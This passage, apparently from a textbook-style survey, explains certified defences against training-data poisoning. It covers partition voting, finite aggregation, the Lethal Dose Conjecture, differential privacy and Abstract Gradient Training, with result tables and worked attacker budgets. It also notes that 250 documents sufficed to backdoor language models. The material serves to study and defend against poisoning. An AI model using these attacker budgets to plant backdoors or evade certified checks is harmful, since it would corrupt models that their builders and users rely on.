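Splitting the data is a strong defence against distant points but can be a weak one against points in range. Suppose the clean points in the running example differ in some irrelevant detail, so that the hash spreads them evenly over 50 parts of 20 points each. A poisoned point at a distance of 1,001 then flips one model instead of the whole classifier, and the attacker needs 26 such points to flip a majority. If a feasible set keeps all points within $|x|\le1$, the attacker needs 21 points to flip one model and 546 to flip 26. Without splitting, the attacker would need 1,001 points, because they would have to outweigh all 1,000 clean points.

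Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Training images | Parts $k$ | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
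| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The certified numbers are small fractions of the training sets, from 0.85% on MNIST down to 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. More parts raise the ceiling, $k/2$, but each model then learns from less data and the votes become closer. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered the median certified number from 9 to 5. It still helped against larger attacks, raising the share of test images certified against 20 poisoned images from 19% to 34%.

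Each certificate covers one prediction, and the attacker might need different poison to change each one, so the certificates slightly understate the accuracy under any single attack. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

Lu and colleagues tested the vote against Gradient Canceling on MNIST. They set the poisoning fraction at 0.8% to roughly match what the median test image can withstand.

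| Model | Accuracy without poison: single model → 1,200 votes → 3,000 votes | Points lost to poison: single model → 1,200 votes → 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% → 91.33% → 89.97% | 8.25 → 4.68 → 4.21 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% → 94.65% → 92.37% | 2.25 → 1.29 → 1.17 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% → 95.53% → 93.15% | 2.77 → 1.66 → 1.52 |

Voting cut the damage by 40% to 49%. It was clearly worthwhile for logistic regression, where using 1,200 votes lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point and prevented a loss of 3.6 points. For the two networks, splitting the data lowered accuracy by more than the attack did. A builder who expected only this attack would have done better with a single network, but voting also protects against much worse attacks.

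### Using each point in several models

The count above assumes that every poisoned point turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Many points cannot do this, because the model they affect already votes for the runner-up or for a third class. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) use this fact in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*.

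They split the data into $kd$ small parts and use each part to train $d$ of $kd$ models, so that each model still sees a share $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned point can now affect $d$ models, which is also a share $1/k$ of the votes. The builder knows how those $d$ models vote at present. If a share $a$ of them votes for the winner and a share $b$ for the runner-up, the point can reduce the gap between the two classes' vote shares by at most

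$$\frac{1+a-b}{k},$$

where the original method has to assume $2/k$. With $a=50\%$ and $b=25\%$, for example, the reduction is at most $1.25/k$. To certify a prediction against $m$ points, the builder adds up the $m$ largest reductions and checks that the gap exceeds them.

With $d=32$, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against ten poisoned images rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. On GTSRB with 100 parts, the share certified against 15 poisoned images rose from 30.2% to 35.0%. Accuracy without poisoning hardly changed. Training takes more computing time, since CIFAR-10 requires 1,600 models instead of 50.

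The builder can instead train the models on random samples of the data. Wang and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned images. Those certificates also had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the builder can only estimate the vote over all possible samples.

### The best count any defence could reach

Improvements to voting schemes may soon reach a limit. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), the same researchers propose a limit for all defences. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs $q$ clean samples to predict the label of a given input accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than some constant times $N/q$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can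 both add and remove samples.

One case they prove is pure memorisation. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated. A learner needs on the order of 100 samples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. In a training set of 10,000, that input appears about 100 times, and an attacker who relabels those 100 samples removes all evidence of its correct label. They also prove the conjecture for classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread, and for a task where the inputs already form perfect clusters and the learner only has to label each cluster.

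A more general argument uses two possible data distributions that give the input different correct labels. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta N$ samples on average. This is consistent with the conjecture but does not prove it in general, because the best learner may need many more than $1/\delta$ samples.

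If the conjecture is true, simple voting is optimal up to a constant factor. A builder with an efficient learner can split the data into parts of about $q$ samples each and train a model on each part. This gives $N/q$ models that are mostly right, and the attacker has to poison a fixed share of them. To withstand more poison, the builder would then need a learner that requires less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the data augmentation, the random alterations that training makes to each image. The new models matched the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with between a quarter and a third of it on GTSRB. With the data split into correspondingly more parts, the vote withstood about twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained the new models for longer, with a lower learning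 rate and smaller batches, so the augmentation may not account for the whole improvement.

The conjecture describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training can be much less robust. For a fixed $q$, the number of poisoned samples that the best defence would tolerate grows with the training set, yet 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested.

### What differential privacy guarantees

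Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training point. It was designed to hide whether a person's data are in the training set, but limiting each point's influence also limits poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studies it as a defence.

A learner that uses random noise is $\alpha$-differentially private if adding or removing one training point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\alpha$. With $m$ poisoned points, the factor is at most $e^{\alpha m}$. Suppose that some harmful outcome has probability $p$ without poison, and the attacker wants to raise it to $q$. The attacker then needs

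$$m\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\ln\frac qp$$

points, wherever they lie. To raise a probability from 1% to 50%, that means at least 4 points at $\alpha=1$, 40 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 392 at $\alpha=0.01$.

A smaller $\alpha$ requires more noise, which lowers the model's accuracy. Suppose the builder of the running example clips each product of label and feature to between $-1$ and $1$, adds up the products, then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\alpha$. The sign of the result becomes the sign of the weight. The clean products add up to 1,000, so without poison the model misclassifies every clean point with probability $\tfrac12e^{-1000\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.01$ this is about 0.002%, and the attacker needs 840 points to raise it to 10%. At $\alpha=0.001$ the probability is already 18% without any poison.

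In this example, clipping provides the protection and the noise only weakens it, since without noise an attacker would need 1,001 points. The noise is useful when a model is too complex to analyse directly, because the bound on $m$ holds for any private learner. The noise also does less harm when there are more clean points. With 10,000 clean points, the builder can use a tenth of the original $\alpha$ at the same risk of failure, and the attacker needs ten times as many points.

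Private training of neural networks normally satisfies a weaker definition of privacy that permits a small additional change in probability, so the attacker may need fewer points than the formula gives. The formula also gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who alters the whole training set. This is consistent with the attack from the previous section that private training failed to stop.

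### Bounding the weights at every training step

Voting and private training both change how the builder trains. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse a single model as it trains. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached under any permitted attack. At each step, it does the following:

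- compute upper and lower limits on each example's gradient, for all weights within the current intervals;
- add the largest change that the permitted number of poisoned points could make to the average gradient;
- move both ends of each interval accordingly.

After training, the builder checks whether any weights in the final intervals would change a prediction. If none would, no permitted attack can change that prediction. The method works with ordinary training if the attacker can make only limited changes to existing points. If the attacker can add arbitrary points, the builder has to clip the gradients, because otherwise one point could change a weight by any amount.

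The intervals can become much wider than the true range of the weights. Suppose the builder in the running example uses the squared loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped to length 1, starts from $w=0$ and processes all the data at every step. The attacker may add up to 100 points. After 10 steps, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.75, which certifies every clean prediction. After 27 steps, its lower end is below zero, so it no longer certifies them. In reality, the weight would approach the range between 0.9 and 1.1 whichever points the attacker added. The interval grows because the method calculates each end using the gradient from the opposite end, as if the weight could be in both places at once.

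The bounds are even looser for models with many weights, because the method assumes the worst attack on each weight separately, and no single set of poisoned points could carry out all of these attacks at once. Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Certificates are also weaker for deep networks and for tasks with more than two classes.

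Sosnin and colleagues certified small models and counted the poisoned points per batch, not per data set. Their main network for predicting household electricity use had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and was trained in batches of 10,000 points. The attacker could make small changes to some or all of these points, and the guaranteed bound on the error grew with the number and size of the changes.

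A larger test used retinal scans and a network with two convolutional layers. The researchers first trained the network without scans of one disease, then added those scans and retrained only the final part of the network, with 3,000 of the new scans in each batch of 6,000. When the attacker could change about 600 labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network, so the builder could no longer be sure that the new data would help. The researchers also computed guarantees for retraining the last layers of a network that steers a car, when an attacker can make small changes to the recorded steering angles.

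On MNIST, against an attacker who flips labels, voting gave better certificates than Abstract Gradient Training at every attack size. But voting used 3,000 models, while Abstract Gradient Training typically takes less than twice as long as training one model normally. A builder can also use Abstract Gradient Training to see how sensitive a model is before deciding whether a stronger defence is worthwhile.

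### Trusted data and the origin of each point

All these certificates become stronger if the builder can trust part of the data. In the example with the distance filter, computing the class centre from a few trusted points would raise the number of poisoned points needed from 391 back to 1,001. Fixing the feasible set in advance has the same advantage. As an example, Steinhardt and colleagues mention text filters that admit only documents containing only approved words.

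Levine and Feizi show that their method works better when the builder can trust the inputs, even if not their labels. In this version, every model learns general features from all the images without labels and uses the labels from only its own part of the data. Each model then needs far fewer labelled images, so the builder can split the data into many more parts with little loss of accuracy.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Label flips withstood by half the test images |
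|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the version that doesn't assume any training data is clean had an accuracy of 70% and withstood 9 added or removed images. On MNIST 1–7, a specialised form withstood 5,952 label flips among 13,007 training images, with a certified accuracy of 95.5%. The label-flip guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also add or change images, because every model in that form learns its features from the same images.

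A builder can also limit how many points an attacker can add. Checking provenance, meaning where each point came from and whether anyone has changed it since, lets the builder exclude unknown sources or cap the number of points from each source. The builder can also use provenance to make a voting certificate count contributors instead of points. If the hash depends on who contributed a point instead of on its content, all of one contributor's points go to the same part. The vote of 8 to 3 then withstands two malicious contributors, however many points each submits.

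This works only if attackers cannot easily pose as many contributors. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that poisoning a system trained on user data may only require creating an account. Checking a web page's address may also not be enough, because a poisoned comment on a reputable site would pass. The builder would need to know who wrote each passage.
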